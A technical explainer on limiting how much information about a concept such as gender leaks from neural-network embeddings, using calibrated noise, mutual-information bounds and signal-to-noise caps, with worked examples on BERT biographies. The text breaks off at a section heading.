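# Adding Calibrated Noise to Activations to Bound Concept Leakage

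## What is concept leakage, and what would a provable bound on it say?

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which outputs a vector of numbers. The vector at a chosen layer is the *activation* for that input, H. For text, engineers often store one such vector per document, called an embedding, for use in other programs that sort, search or classify the documents. An embedding usually contains more information than those programs need. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) lists writing style, topic, and the author's gender or race among the properties that text embeddings may encode. Any such property is a *concept*, and *concept leakage* is the amount of information about it that the vector reveals. Adding random noise of a known size to the activation is one way to provably limit that amount.

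Suppose a company runs short professional biographies through BERT, a text encoder, and wants to share the embeddings so that others can predict each person's profession, without revealing gender. The concept label C is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for a biography of a man. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the collection has equal numbers of both, so that p, the probability that C = 1, is ½. Before releasing the embeddings, the company can apply *concept erasure*, a transformation that removes information about C while keeping as much other information as possible. It can do this by adding a random vector N to each embedding H, so that outsiders see only the *noisy activation* T = H + N.

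Research on concept bottleneck models uses the word "leakage" differently. These networks first score a list of human-named concepts and then predict from the scores alone, and leakage there means unintended information that the scores carry beyond the named concepts. In the biography example, leakage is information about a label in an activation, and it can occur in a network without a concept bottleneck.

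### What a failed probe proves

Researchers test an erasure by training a *probe*, a classifier that predicts C from the activation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) scores a probe by how far its prediction loss falls below that of the best constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every input. In the biography example, a constant predictor is right half the time, so a probe with 50% accuracy has found no information about C.

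A concept can remain in a representation even when a probe fails to find it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, an older kind of text embedding with one fixed vector per word. They took the 7,500 words that lean most towards "he" and the 7,500 that lean most towards "she", and trained a linear classifier to separate these from each other and from neutral words. They then projected the vectors to remove the directions this classifier relied on, and repeated the procedure for 35 rounds. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, also did no better than chance. But a small neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so an auditor who used only the first two probes would have wrongly concluded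 that gender was gone.

Training the network against a probe does not guarantee that an attribute is gone either. Ravfogel and colleagues describe experiments by Elazar and Goldberg in which an attribute seemed protected after such training, but other classifiers of the same architecture could often still extract it. Nonlinear erasure has improved since, but Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that existing methods offer limited guarantees, so the attribute may only be harder to recover. For their own method, they prove that if an autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly and its erased vector is statistically independent of the concept, no probe can extract any information about the concept from that vector. Training may not meet those conditions, so they also rely on probes. On BERT embeddings of biographies, they report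 a gender accuracy of around 56%, which they treat as approximately chance.

Better probes would help only up to a point, because a successful probe gives only a lower bound on how much leaks. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) note in *LEACE* that an embedding could, in the worst case, hold the label in encrypted form, which no feasible probe would find. A guarantee therefore has to give an upper bound on what any probe could extract.

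### Counting information in nats

The bound must apply to a quantity that does not depend on the choice of probe. The standard one is mutual information, which is defined using two simpler ideas.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a label is. For a binary label with probability p it is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

(Textbooks usually write entropy as H, but here H already denotes the activation.) With the natural logarithm, the unit of entropy is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. In the balanced example, h(½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the maximum for a binary label. If nine biographies in ten described men, the entropy would be 0.325 nats, because a guess of "man" would already be right 90% of the time.

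The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is defined as D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the possible outcomes x, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If P gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and Q gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 nats.

*Mutual information*, I(C;T), is the average KL divergence between an ideal observer's beliefs about C after seeing T and its beliefs before. It equals the entropy of C minus the average entropy that remains once T is known. If T is a single flag that matches the person's gender in 60% of biographies, for women and men alike, either value of the flag moves the observer's odds from 50:50 to 60:40. I(C;T) is then about 0.020 nats, or 3% of the 0.693 available. The value is zero exactly when T and C are independent,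 and 0.693 when T determines C.

Concept leakage is the mutual information between a concept and the released vector. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure as zero leakage, and sets the practical problem as keeping as much information as possible about the original vector while holding leakage at or below a small constant ε. The designer must choose ε, the *leakage limit*.

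The *data processing inequality* is the rule that computation on T alone cannot increase its information about C. Suppose a second program receives the flag and randomly flips it one time in ten. Its output matches gender in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of cases, and the information drops from 0.020 to 0.013 nats. No further computation on that output alone can restore the lost information. A probe's prediction is also a computation on T, so a limit on I(C;T) limits every probe, whatever its architecture or computing budget. I(C;T) also includes encrypted information, so the cap is stricter than protection against realistic attackers would require.

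The same reasoning applies to decisions other than guessing gender. Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that if a representation has bounded mutual information with a protected attribute, any algorithm that relies on the representation alone has a bounded *parity gap*, the difference between the rates at which it selects members of two groups. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses this result for all downstream models and tasks.

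Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* acknowledges. If an estimate of I(C;T) from a sample of biographies is too low, it makes leakage look smaller than it is, as a failed probe can. A provable bound has to be derived from how T is computed. This is one reason to add noise with a known distribution, since a deterministic network may preserve all the information in its input.

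### From nats to accuracy

Few people have an intuition for 0.01 nats. For a balanced binary concept, a short derivation turns the number into a ceiling on accuracy.

Let P₁ be the distribution of T for biographies of women and P₀ its distribution for biographies of men. The best possible probe guesses "woman" wherever P₁ assigns the higher probability. Its accuracy is ½ + V/2, where V is the *total variation distance* between P₁ and P₀, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The probe is at chance when the distributions are identical (V = 0) and always right when they don't overlap (V = 1).

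The next step ties V to the leakage. Write M for the even mixture of P₁ and P₀, which is the distribution of T when nobody knows the gender. Mutual information is then

I(C;T) = ½ D(P₁‖M) + ½ D(P₀‖M).

Pinsker's inequality states that a KL divergence, in nats, is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. M lies halfway between P₁ and P₀, so each of them is at distance V/2 from it, and each divergence is at least 2(V/2)² = V²/2. Hence I(C;T) ≥ V²/2, or V ≤ √(2I). Putting this into the formula for the best probe gives

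best accuracy ≤ ½ + √(I/2).

At I = 0.01 nats, the right-hand side is 0.5 + √0.005 ≈ 0.571, so no probe that sees only T can guess gender correctly more than about 57.1% of the time, on average over the population. The flag from before leaks 0.0201 nats. The formula caps accuracy at 60.03% for that leakage, and the flag's true accuracy is 60%, so for small leakages the cap is nearly as low as it could be.

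A probe's accuracy may fall below the ceiling. The appendix to *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) explains that, in the binary case, a given amount of mutual information sets an upper and a lower limit on the best accuracy, which can fall anywhere between them. This is because the same average leakage can arise in different ways. A leakage of 0.01 nats may mean that every embedding tilts the odds slightly, to about 57:43, or that 1.4% of the embeddings reveal gender with certainty and the rest reveal nothing. In the second case, the best accuracy is only 50.7%, but the low average does not protect the people in that 1.4%.

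| Leakage I(C;T), in nats | Best accuracy is at least | Best accuracy is at most | Parity gap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 52.2% | 4.5 points |
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 57.1% | 14.1 points |
| 0.05 | 53.6% | 65.8% | 31.6 points |
| 0.1 | 57.2% | 72.4% | 44.7 points |
| 0.5 | 86.1% | 100% | 100 points |

The last column follows from V ≤ √(2I), since no yes-or-no decision based on T alone can separate the two groups by more than V. Because of the square root, halving the bound on a probe's advantage over chance requires cutting leakage by a factor of four. The formula is loose at higher leakage. At 0.5 nats it allows perfect accuracy, although certainty about a balanced label requires 0.693 nats, and a sharper inequality (Fano's) limits accuracy at 0.5 nats to about 95%. Leakage limits set for privacy will be far below 0.5 nats. The calculation has to change for an unbalanced concept,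 because always guessing the more common label already beats 50%.

### The guarantee that linear erasure gives

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a well-known method from Belrose and colleagues, comes with a proof, but not of a bound of this kind. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the part that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. Among all transformations of its type that achieve the guarantee, it changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance. On BERT embeddings of biographies, for example, it lowered the accuracy of profession prediction only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

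After LEACE, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss function. Belrose and colleagues call this property linear guardedness and prove that it holds exactly when every class has the same mean embedding. In the biography example, the *class separation* δ, the vector between the women's and men's mean embeddings, must be zero. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss over each group's biographies is at least the loss of its average prediction. That average prediction is its prediction at the group's average embedding, which is the same for women and men. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant that gives this prediction for everyone.

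Two groups can have equal means but different distributions. Suppose an embedding is a single number that is 0 for every man, while for women it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 one-third of the time. Both means are 0, so the guarantee holds. Yet the rule "anything other than 0 is a woman" identifies every person's gender correctly, so the leakage is the maximum, 0.693 nats. Even a linear score with a cut-off at −½ is right in five cases out of six, which the theorem does not rule out because accuracy is not a convex loss.

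The GloVe experiment shows the same gap in real vectors. After linear probes had dropped to chance, an accuracy of 85.0% was still possible on a balanced label. By Fano's inequality, this implies that the vectors carry at least 0.27 nats of information about the label, or about 39% of the label's entropy. Belrose and colleagues state that their kind of erasure minimises the information that a restricted family of classifiers can use. That quantity is a lower bound on mutual information, so reducing it to zero does not limit how large the mutual information can be. Linear erasure can still be worth doing before adding noise, but it cannot replace the noise.

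LEACE's guarantee has two further limits that matter in practice. He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it holds on the data used to fit LEACE and does not automatically carry over to new data. It also applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. The researchers applied LEACE to embeddings from four image models, over 85 pairs of attributes of celebrity photographs. With all four models, information about the targeted attribute remained among images with the same value of the other attribute. Similarly, embeddings of biographies could hide gender overall but reveal it among nurses. A cap on I(C;T) has this second limit too, because an observer who already knows that someone is a nurse has more information than T alone.

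## Why does bounding the leakage call for a noisy network?

A company that released its embeddings without noise would leak I(C;H), the information that the clean activation carries about gender. It could try to reduce this leakage through training, or by taking the embeddings from a deep, narrow layer that has less room for information. Neither approach gives a guarantee if the network is *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same activation. Such a network can keep almost everything about its input in tiny differences between activations, and a difference in the tenth decimal place counts as much toward mutual information as a large one.

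### Information about the input and information about the label

I(X;H) is the information the activation H carries about the whole input X, such as the full text of a biography. It is easy to confuse with I(C;H), the information H carries about one label C.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains why I(X;H) is uninformative in most deterministic networks. If X varies continuously, as the loudness of a sound does, and every neuron applies a smooth function with a strictly positive slope, such as tanh or the sigmoid, then I(X;H) is infinite at every layer for almost all choices of weights. This is because a real number has infinitely many digits, and a layer without noise can pass them all on. If X is instead one of n equally likely items, I(X;H) equals ln n, the entropy of X, as long as no two items produce the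 same activation. With strictly increasing activation functions, almost any choice of weights gives each item a different activation, even in a layer with a single neuron. For 10,000 distinct biographies, I(X;H) would be 9.21 nats at every layer, both before and after training.

I(C;H) can never be infinite, because it cannot exceed the label's entropy. The literature sometimes confuses it with the layer's information about the input. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) states that a layer's information about a sensitive attribute is infinite when its neurons use the sigmoid or tanh, but this can hold only for information about a continuous input. The problem with I(C;H) is that it may not fall at all from one layer to the next.

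Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, prove this for networks whose layers are *injective*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. At every layer of such a network,

I(C;H) = I(C;X).

Computing H from X cannot add information about C, by the data processing inequality. If the layers are injective, X is also a function of H, so computing X from H cannot add any either. H and X must therefore contain the same amount of information about C.

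In a collection where each biography is a different text with one recorded gender, the text determines the label. I(C;X) is then the full 0.693 nats, and every injective layer leaks all of it, however long an engineer trains the network against a probe. Projection has the same problem. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender directions from the GloVe vectors, two words could become indistinguishable only if their vectors differed only in those directions. In a wider population, where some biographies give no clue to gender, I(C;X) is lower than 0.693 nats, and an injective layer leaks that lower amount.

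The theorem's proof assumes that each layer is one-to-one, which depends on the weights as well as on an injective activation function. A layer whose weights are all zero gives every input the same output. With continuous data, a layer with fewer neurons than input dimensions must map some different inputs to the same output. If X consists of two independent numbers and C depends only on the first, a neuron that receives only the second carries no information about C. Adding layers can therefore remove concept information, but a designer cannot assume that it has.

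Cerrato and colleagues (the 2024 paper) list several ways around the theorem:

- **ReLU neurons** output zero for every negative input, so they can merge different inputs. But for a finite dataset, the information then takes only finitely many values and jumps between them as the weights change. Gradient descent has no slope to follow.
- **Low-precision arithmetic** also merges inputs, since a computer rounds the sigmoid to exactly 1 once its argument is large enough.
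- **Random layers** break the one-to-one link between input and activation.

Rounding may remove much less information than one would expect. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They then kept only one bit per neuron, recording whether its output was positive. Over 10,000 images, the entropy of these patterns in the hidden layers was still about ln 10,000, so nearly every image had its own pattern.

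A probe can do worse at a deeper layer even when no information has been lost. Cerrato and colleagues point out that the layer may have moved the two groups closer together, making them harder for a classifier to separate. They used automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of classifier and their settings, to look for sensitive attributes in the outputs of eight fairness methods on six datasets. They concluded that deterministic methods without quantization have serious problems removing information about these attributes, even though their outputs can look fair at first.

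### Injective language models

Text is discrete, so I(X;H) is finite for a language model even if its layers are injective. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) reports a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) about decoder-only transformers, the architecture of GPT-style models. They prove that the map from a prompt to the model's hidden state, its activation at a given layer, is *almost surely* injective. This means that if the initial weights are random in the standard way, the probability that two different prompts share a hidden state is zero. They also prove that training by gradient descent never introduces such a collision.

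A theorem of this kind assumes exact arithmetic, so it may not hold exactly in real models. The researchers therefore tested six production-scale transformers and found no collisions in billions of comparisons. They also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs the prompt from a hidden state in time proportional to the prompt's length. Bell built a different inverter, which recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from hidden states with no added noise.

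Storing a hidden state from one of these models is in effect storing the prompt, so a concept that can be read from the prompt can in principle be read from the hidden state. The theorem does not cover BERT, which is an encoder. But a designer who claims that a deterministic transformer has discarded a concept now needs to show where the model maps two different texts to the same activation.

### Turning the layer into a channel

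Goldfeld and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about how networks learn. Earlier researchers had tracked I(X;H) during training by dividing each neuron's range into bins and counting how often activations fell into each combination of bins. Their estimates rose and then fell, which they took as evidence that the network was compressing its input. But the network had 4,096 possible inputs and tanh neurons, so the true value was constant at ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the shape of the curve depended on the width of the bins, and that with very narrow bins it was almost flat at 8.3. The wide bins had measured how closely the activations clustered. An auditor who estimates concept leakage with wide bins can make the same mistake and report low leakage even when the concept can be fully recovered from the activations.

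Their solution was to make the network itself random. Each hidden layer computes

T = f(T_previous) + N,

where f is the layer's usual function, T_previous is the noisy activation of the layer before, and N is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every neuron. The output layer gets no noise. In this report's notation, f(T_previous) is the activation H.

The framework had to meet three requirements. The randomness had to be part of how the network operates, so that the information would depend on what the network had learned. The noise had to be isotropic, like the equal bins of the earlier studies, so that the results would be comparable. The trained network also had to stay close to the ones people use in practice. Only the first requirement is essential for a leakage bound. A designer who wants to hide one concept doesn't need to match the earlier bins, and can add more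 noise in some directions than in others.

The added noise makes the layer a Gaussian channel, the standard model of a noisy radio link. The activation H is the transmitted signal and T is the received signal. Each input produces a cloud of possible values of T centred on its activation, and the more two clouds overlap, the harder it is for an observer to tell their inputs apart. If two activations are 0.01 apart and σ is 0.1, the best guess about which of them produced T is right only 52% of the time, whereas without noise it would always be right. I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that an observer can distinguish.

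The smallest network in the paper is a single tanh neuron that receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to learn to separate 3 from the rest, with noise of σ = 0.01 added to its output. Suppose the four inputs are equally likely. At the start, the neuron's weight is zero, so the noisy output T has the same distribution for every input and I(X;T) is zero. As the weight grows, the four distributions move apart and the information rises towards ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Later, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 all approach −1, the lower limit of tanh. Their distributions merge, and the information falls towards 0.56 nats, the entropy of a three-to-one split. Without noise, the four outputs H would stay distinct at any nonzero weight, and I(X;H) would remain at 1.39 nats.

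How much this merging hides depends on the concept C. If C is whether the input is 3, which is the label the neuron is learning, I(C;T) is 0.56 nats both before and after the clouds merge. If C is whether the input is positive, I(C;T) falls from 0.69 to 0.22 nats, because the input 1 has become indistinguishable from the two negative inputs. Training on a task can blur a concept that cuts across the task's classes, but it sharpens one that matches them.

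Training also doesn't reliably cause clustering. In the network with 4,096 inputs, now with σ = 0.005, Goldfeld and colleagues saw I(X;T) in the fifth layer rise until epoch 28 and begin to fall around epoch 80, as the activations gathered in opposite corners of their range. They then trained the same network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal. With the penalty, the activations didn't cluster and I(X;T) didn't fall, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without it. Good performance on the task is therefore not evidence that a network has discarded information.

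### How much noise the network tolerated

To check the third requirement, Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST at several noise levels. They added the noise after each tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. For comparison, they trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. Each figure is an average over eight random seeds.

| Training condition | Errors on 10,000 validation images (mean ± standard deviation) |
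|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |
| Dropout, probability 0.2 | 39 ± 3.9 |

Up to σ = 0.1, the noise made no visible difference, and the activations stayed similar to those of the noiseless network. At σ = 0.5, the error rate was 22%.

The researchers switched the noise off at test time, so the figures in this table come from networks that trained with noise but ran without it. They don't show how well a network classifies when noise protects its activations, and such a network could do worse. The experiment also did not measure how well the noise hides any concept. Noise that makes the information finite and meaningful can still be much too weak to hide one. At σ = 0.1, a layer of 128 tanh neurons could in principle still carry up to 64 × ln(1 + 1/0.1²) ≈ 295 nats about its input, while 0.693 nats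 are enough to reveal a balanced label.

### Noise in the release and noise in the measurement

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy distinguish noise that is part of the network from noise that a researcher adds only to take a measurement. Some earlier studies added Gaussian noise to activations when estimating information, but the networks ran without it. Their estimates therefore depend on a noise level that the researchers chose and that is not part of the network.

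This distinction determines whether there is any protection. Suppose the company computes I(C;H + N), finds that it is 0.01 nats, and then releases H. Outsiders receive H, so the leakage is I(C;H), which could be the full 0.693 nats. The company could make any embedding look safe by choosing a large enough σ for the calculation. Training with noise and then switching it off, as in the MNIST test, has the same problem, because the network is deterministic again when it runs.

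If the company instead trains its encoder without noise but adds noise to every embedding before release, outsiders see only T, so a bound on I(C;T) applies to them. Training with noise may help later layers cope with it, but the bound does not require it. Nor does the bound require noise at every layer, which Goldfeld and colleagues' framework uses. Noise at one layer limits leakage through anything computed from that layer's output alone, but it doesn't limit what an observer can learn from an earlier layer.

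### Random bits instead of Gaussian noise

A layer can also be random without Gaussian noise. In the *stochastically quantized* layers of Cerrato and colleagues (2022), each neuron outputs a single random bit. The neuron computes a number θ between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, then outputs 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. Only one layer of the network has to work like this.

The leakage from a single neuron is then simple to calculate. Let q₁ be the average of θ over biographies of women and q₀ the average over biographies of men. With h again the entropy of a binary variable, the neuron leaks

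h(p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀) − p·h(q₁) − (1 − p)·h(q₀).

With p = ½, q₁ = 0.6 and q₀ = 0.4, this gives 0.020 nats, the same as for the flag that matched gender 60% of the time. The training procedure sums this quantity over all neurons and penalises the total. Cerrato and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the resulting bits predicted the sensitive attribute on test data about as accurately as random guessing.

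The total is not always an upper bound on what the whole layer leaks, although they also present it as one. Suppose two neurons each output 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and a biography is of a woman exactly when the two bits differ. Either bit alone reveals nothing about gender, so the total is zero, but the two bits together determine it. The proof assumes that informativeness, the sum of the single-neuron leakages minus the leakage of the whole layer, is never negative, but here it is −0.693 nats. The bound holds if the neurons are independent of each other within each group, but neurons that process the same biography usually aren't. A designer who wants a guarantee from random bits therefore has to analyse the layer as a whole, and the same is true of Gaussian noise.

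### Estimating the leakage from samples

With noise in the network, I(C;T) depends on σ and on the arrangement of the activations, but it usually has no exact formula. Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions*, developed a way to estimate it that makes use of the known noise distribution. It relies on *differential entropy*, the version of entropy for continuous variables. For a vector with density g, this is the average of −ln g. Writing it as ent, to avoid confusion with h, the leakage is

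I(C;T) = ent(T) − p·ent(T | C = 1) − (1 − p)·ent(T | C = 0).

For the biographies, the calculation would go as follows:

1. Run n biographies through the encoder and record their clean activations. If earlier layers also have noise, leave it on.
2. Place a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ on each recorded activation, and average the n clouds. This Gaussian mixture approximates the distribution of T. It would be exactly right if the n biographies were the whole population.
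3. Build a second mixture from the women's activations only, and a third from the men's.
4. Estimate the entropy of each mixture by Monte Carlo integration. Pick one of its centres, add random noise, compute −ln of the mixture's density at that point, and average over many repetitions.
5. Put the three entropies into the formula, with the share of women in the sample as p.

Step 4 is the less demanding part. For activations between −1 and 1, the proven bound on its mean squared error grows only in proportion to the dimension d, the number of neurons in the layer, and shrinks with every additional draw. The harder problem is that n biographies may represent the population poorly. For the related estimate of I(X;T), with activations in the same range, Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the average error is at most

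[8cᵈ + d·ln(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√n),

where c is a constant greater than 1. The √n is good news. General-purpose estimators, which treat the distribution of T as unknown, often have errors that shrink only at about the rate n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the error would then take about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times for an error that shrinks as 1/√n.

A better method would not remove the cᵈ. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* that every good estimator of ent(T) needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d in the worst case. Their proof uses the channel interpretation. The number of distinguishable signals that a d-dimensional Gaussian channel can carry grows exponentially with d. If H can be any of those signals, with unknown probabilities, then estimating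 the entropy of T amounts to estimating the entropy of a distribution over exponentially many outcomes.

Even for a small network, with three to ten neurons in each hidden layer, the theorem required 4·10⁹ samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats in I(X;T). That many was impractical, so Goldfeld and colleagues used 4·10⁶ and found that adding more did not change the result. Their approach is reasonable for plotting a curve that goes up to 8 nats, but an error of 0.8 nats is more than a balanced label's entire entropy. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.01 nats would take 6,400 times the theorem's 4·10⁹ samples, or about 2.6·10¹³. A stable estimate is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Goldfeld and colleagues warn in their appendix, repeated estimates can agree with each other and still be far from the truth.

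For real embeddings, the worst case requires an infeasible number of samples. With σ around 0.1, avoiding bias in ent(T) then takes at least 2^(0.99d) samples, where d is the embedding's dimension. BERT's standard embedding has 768 dimensions, which puts this minimum at about 10²²⁹. Real activations may be much easier than the worst case, and errors in the three entropies may partly cancel, but a guarantee can't depend on either.

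If the sample has the same proportion of women as the population, and the Monte Carlo error is negligible, the estimate of I(C;T) is on average at least as high as the true leakage. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because mutual information is a convex function of the two groups' distributions when p is fixed. A single estimate can still be too low, and in high dimensions the overestimate can make the answer useless. If the noise is small enough that none of the n clouds overlap, the estimator returns the full 0.693 nats for a balanced sample, even if the labels were assigned at random. A usable upper bound for a 768-dimensional embedding has to come from an inequality that needs only a few summary statistics, such as the class separation and the noise variance.

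## How does the signal-to-noise ratio along a concept direction cap the leakage?

For Gaussian noise there is such an inequality. It needs only the share p of biographies that describe women, the class separation δ and the variance of the noise. The derivation is easiest in an idealised case, where gender does nothing to an embedding except shift it by δ. The clean activation is then

H = μ₀ + C·δ + W,

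where μ₀ is the men's mean embedding and W is everything else that varies between biographies, such as profession, length and style. W averages zero and has the same distribution for women and men. In real embeddings, gender may also change the spread or shape of the distribution, and a formula that uses only δ misses any such difference.

The derivation can leave out W because W is independent of gender. An observer who knew both W and T would have at least as much information about C as one who knew only T, and could subtract W from T to get μ₀ + C·δ + N. Any cap on the leakage from this simpler vector is therefore also a cap on I(C;T), whatever the distribution of W.

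### From 768 numbers to one

In the idealised case, only one direction of the 768-dimensional embedding matters. With isotropic noise, we can rotate the axes so that the first one points along δ. The first coordinate is then C·‖δ‖ plus a constant and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The other 767 contain only noise that is independent of the noise in the first, so an observer who discards them loses no information about C. Taricco (2010), in *A Lower Bound to the Receiver Operating Characteristic*, proves this equivalence for any p. That paper is about radio sensing, where the binary label is whether a licensed transmitter is on or off and a group of sensors has to decide which.

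The signal C·‖δ‖ has variance p(1−p)‖δ‖², because C is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is this variance divided by that of the noise:

SNR = p(1−p)‖δ‖²/σ².

Since ‖δ‖ is the length of the whole shift vector, small shifts in many coordinates add up to a large one. Suppose gender shifts each of the 768 coordinates by a tenth of σ. Then ‖δ‖ is 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8 times σ. For a balanced label, a probe that reads a single coordinate is right 52.0% of the time, while the best probe on the whole vector is right 91.7% of the time. An audit that tests neurons one at a time would therefore miss the leakage from the vector as a whole.

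Anisotropic noise, with covariance Σ, takes one more step. Multiply the vector by Σ^(−1/2), which does for correlated coordinates what dividing by the standard deviation does for a single one. The step is reversible, so it preserves the information about C. The noise becomes isotropic with variance 1, and the separation becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ, whose squared length is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The general formula is therefore

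SNR = p(1−p)·δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

In the original coordinates, the single number δᵀΣ⁻¹T contains all the information about C. The observer should therefore project T onto Σ⁻¹δ rather than δ, which gives more weight to directions with less noise. For example, let δ = (1, 1), with a noise variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. For a balanced label, the best probe that projects onto δ reaches 67.3% accuracy, while projecting onto Σ⁻¹δ = (1, ¼) gives 71.2%. A designer who measures the SNR along δ would get 0.20 instead of the true value of 0.31.

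### The cap

Let S be the one coordinate that matters, under isotropic noise. In terms of differential entropy,

I(C;S) = ent(S) − ent(S | C).

Once C is known, only the noise is uncertain. The second term is therefore the entropy of a Gaussian with variance σ², which is ½ ln(2πeσ²). The first term has no simple formula, because S is a mixture of two Gaussians. But its variance is easy to find: the signal and the noise are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(1 + SNR). Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so ent(S) is at most ½ ln(2πeσ²(1 + SNR)). Subtracting the two gives

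I(C;T) ≤ ½ ln(1 + SNR).

The same formula holds for anisotropic noise with the general SNR, because the rescaling has already turned that case into the isotropic one.

The right-hand side is the capacity of the Gaussian channel, which is the information that a Gaussian signal of the same variance would convey. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (Eftekhari and Papyan, 2025) presents the underlying theorem as a game in which one player chooses the signal to maximise the information and the other chooses the noise to minimise it. If the means and variances are fixed, both players do best with a Gaussian. Eftekhari and Papyan use this result to argue for training networks with Gaussian-shaped activations. The theorem also implies that a two-valued concept label leaks less than the cap allows, because its distribution is far from Gaussian.

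Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, the leakage is also at most SNR/2. It cannot exceed the label's entropy, h(p), either.

### How close the cap is to the exact leakage

When W does not vary, the leakage has an exact formula, although it contains an integral that a computer has to evaluate. For a balanced label, Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, give it as

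I(C;T) = SNR − ∫ φ(y) ln cosh(SNR − √SNR·y) dy,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all real y. Taricco's theorem extends the formula to any p. With d = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the *separation-to-noise ratio*, and Z a standard normal variable, it becomes

I(C;T) = h(p) − (1−p)·E ln(1 + (p/(1−p))·e^(dZ − d²/2)) − p·E ln(1 + ((1−p)/p)·e^(dZ − d²/2)),

where E denotes the average over Z. (Taricco's "SNR" is d²/4, which matches the definition used here only when p = ½.) For isotropic noise, d is simply ‖δ‖/σ.

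The best possible probe picks the more probable label given T. Santhi and Vardy call this the maximum a posteriori rule in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*. With balanced classes, the probe picks the label whose mean is nearer after the rescaling. It is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Separation-to-noise ratio d | SNR | Cap, ½ ln(1 + SNR) | Exact leakage | Best accuracy |
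|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 nats | 0.00125 nats | 52.0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.112 nats | 0.111 nats | 69.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.347 nats | 0.337 nats | 84.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.805 nats | 0.633 nats | 97.7% |

The table is for p = ½. If W varies from one biography to the next, the last two columns become upper limits, because the variation can hide some of the shift.

The last cap, 0.805 nats, is uninformative because it exceeds the label's entropy of 0.693 nats. For a balanced label, the cap stops being useful at SNR = 3, where the separation is about 3.5 times the noise. A Gaussian signal could keep conveying more information as the noise shrinks, but a binary label can't reveal more than its entropy.

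When the label is unbalanced, the best probe may be barely more accurate than always guessing the majority class, even though the mutual information is above zero. Suppose one biography in ten describes a woman, and d = 1. The SNR is then 0.09, the cap is 0.0431 nats and the exact leakage is 0.0427 nats. The best probe is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% for always guessing "man". But T still changes the odds for individual biographies. If a biography's coordinate along δ lies two noise standard deviations above the men's mean, the probability that it describes a woman rises from 10% to 33%.

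### Why the formulas agree when the noise is strong

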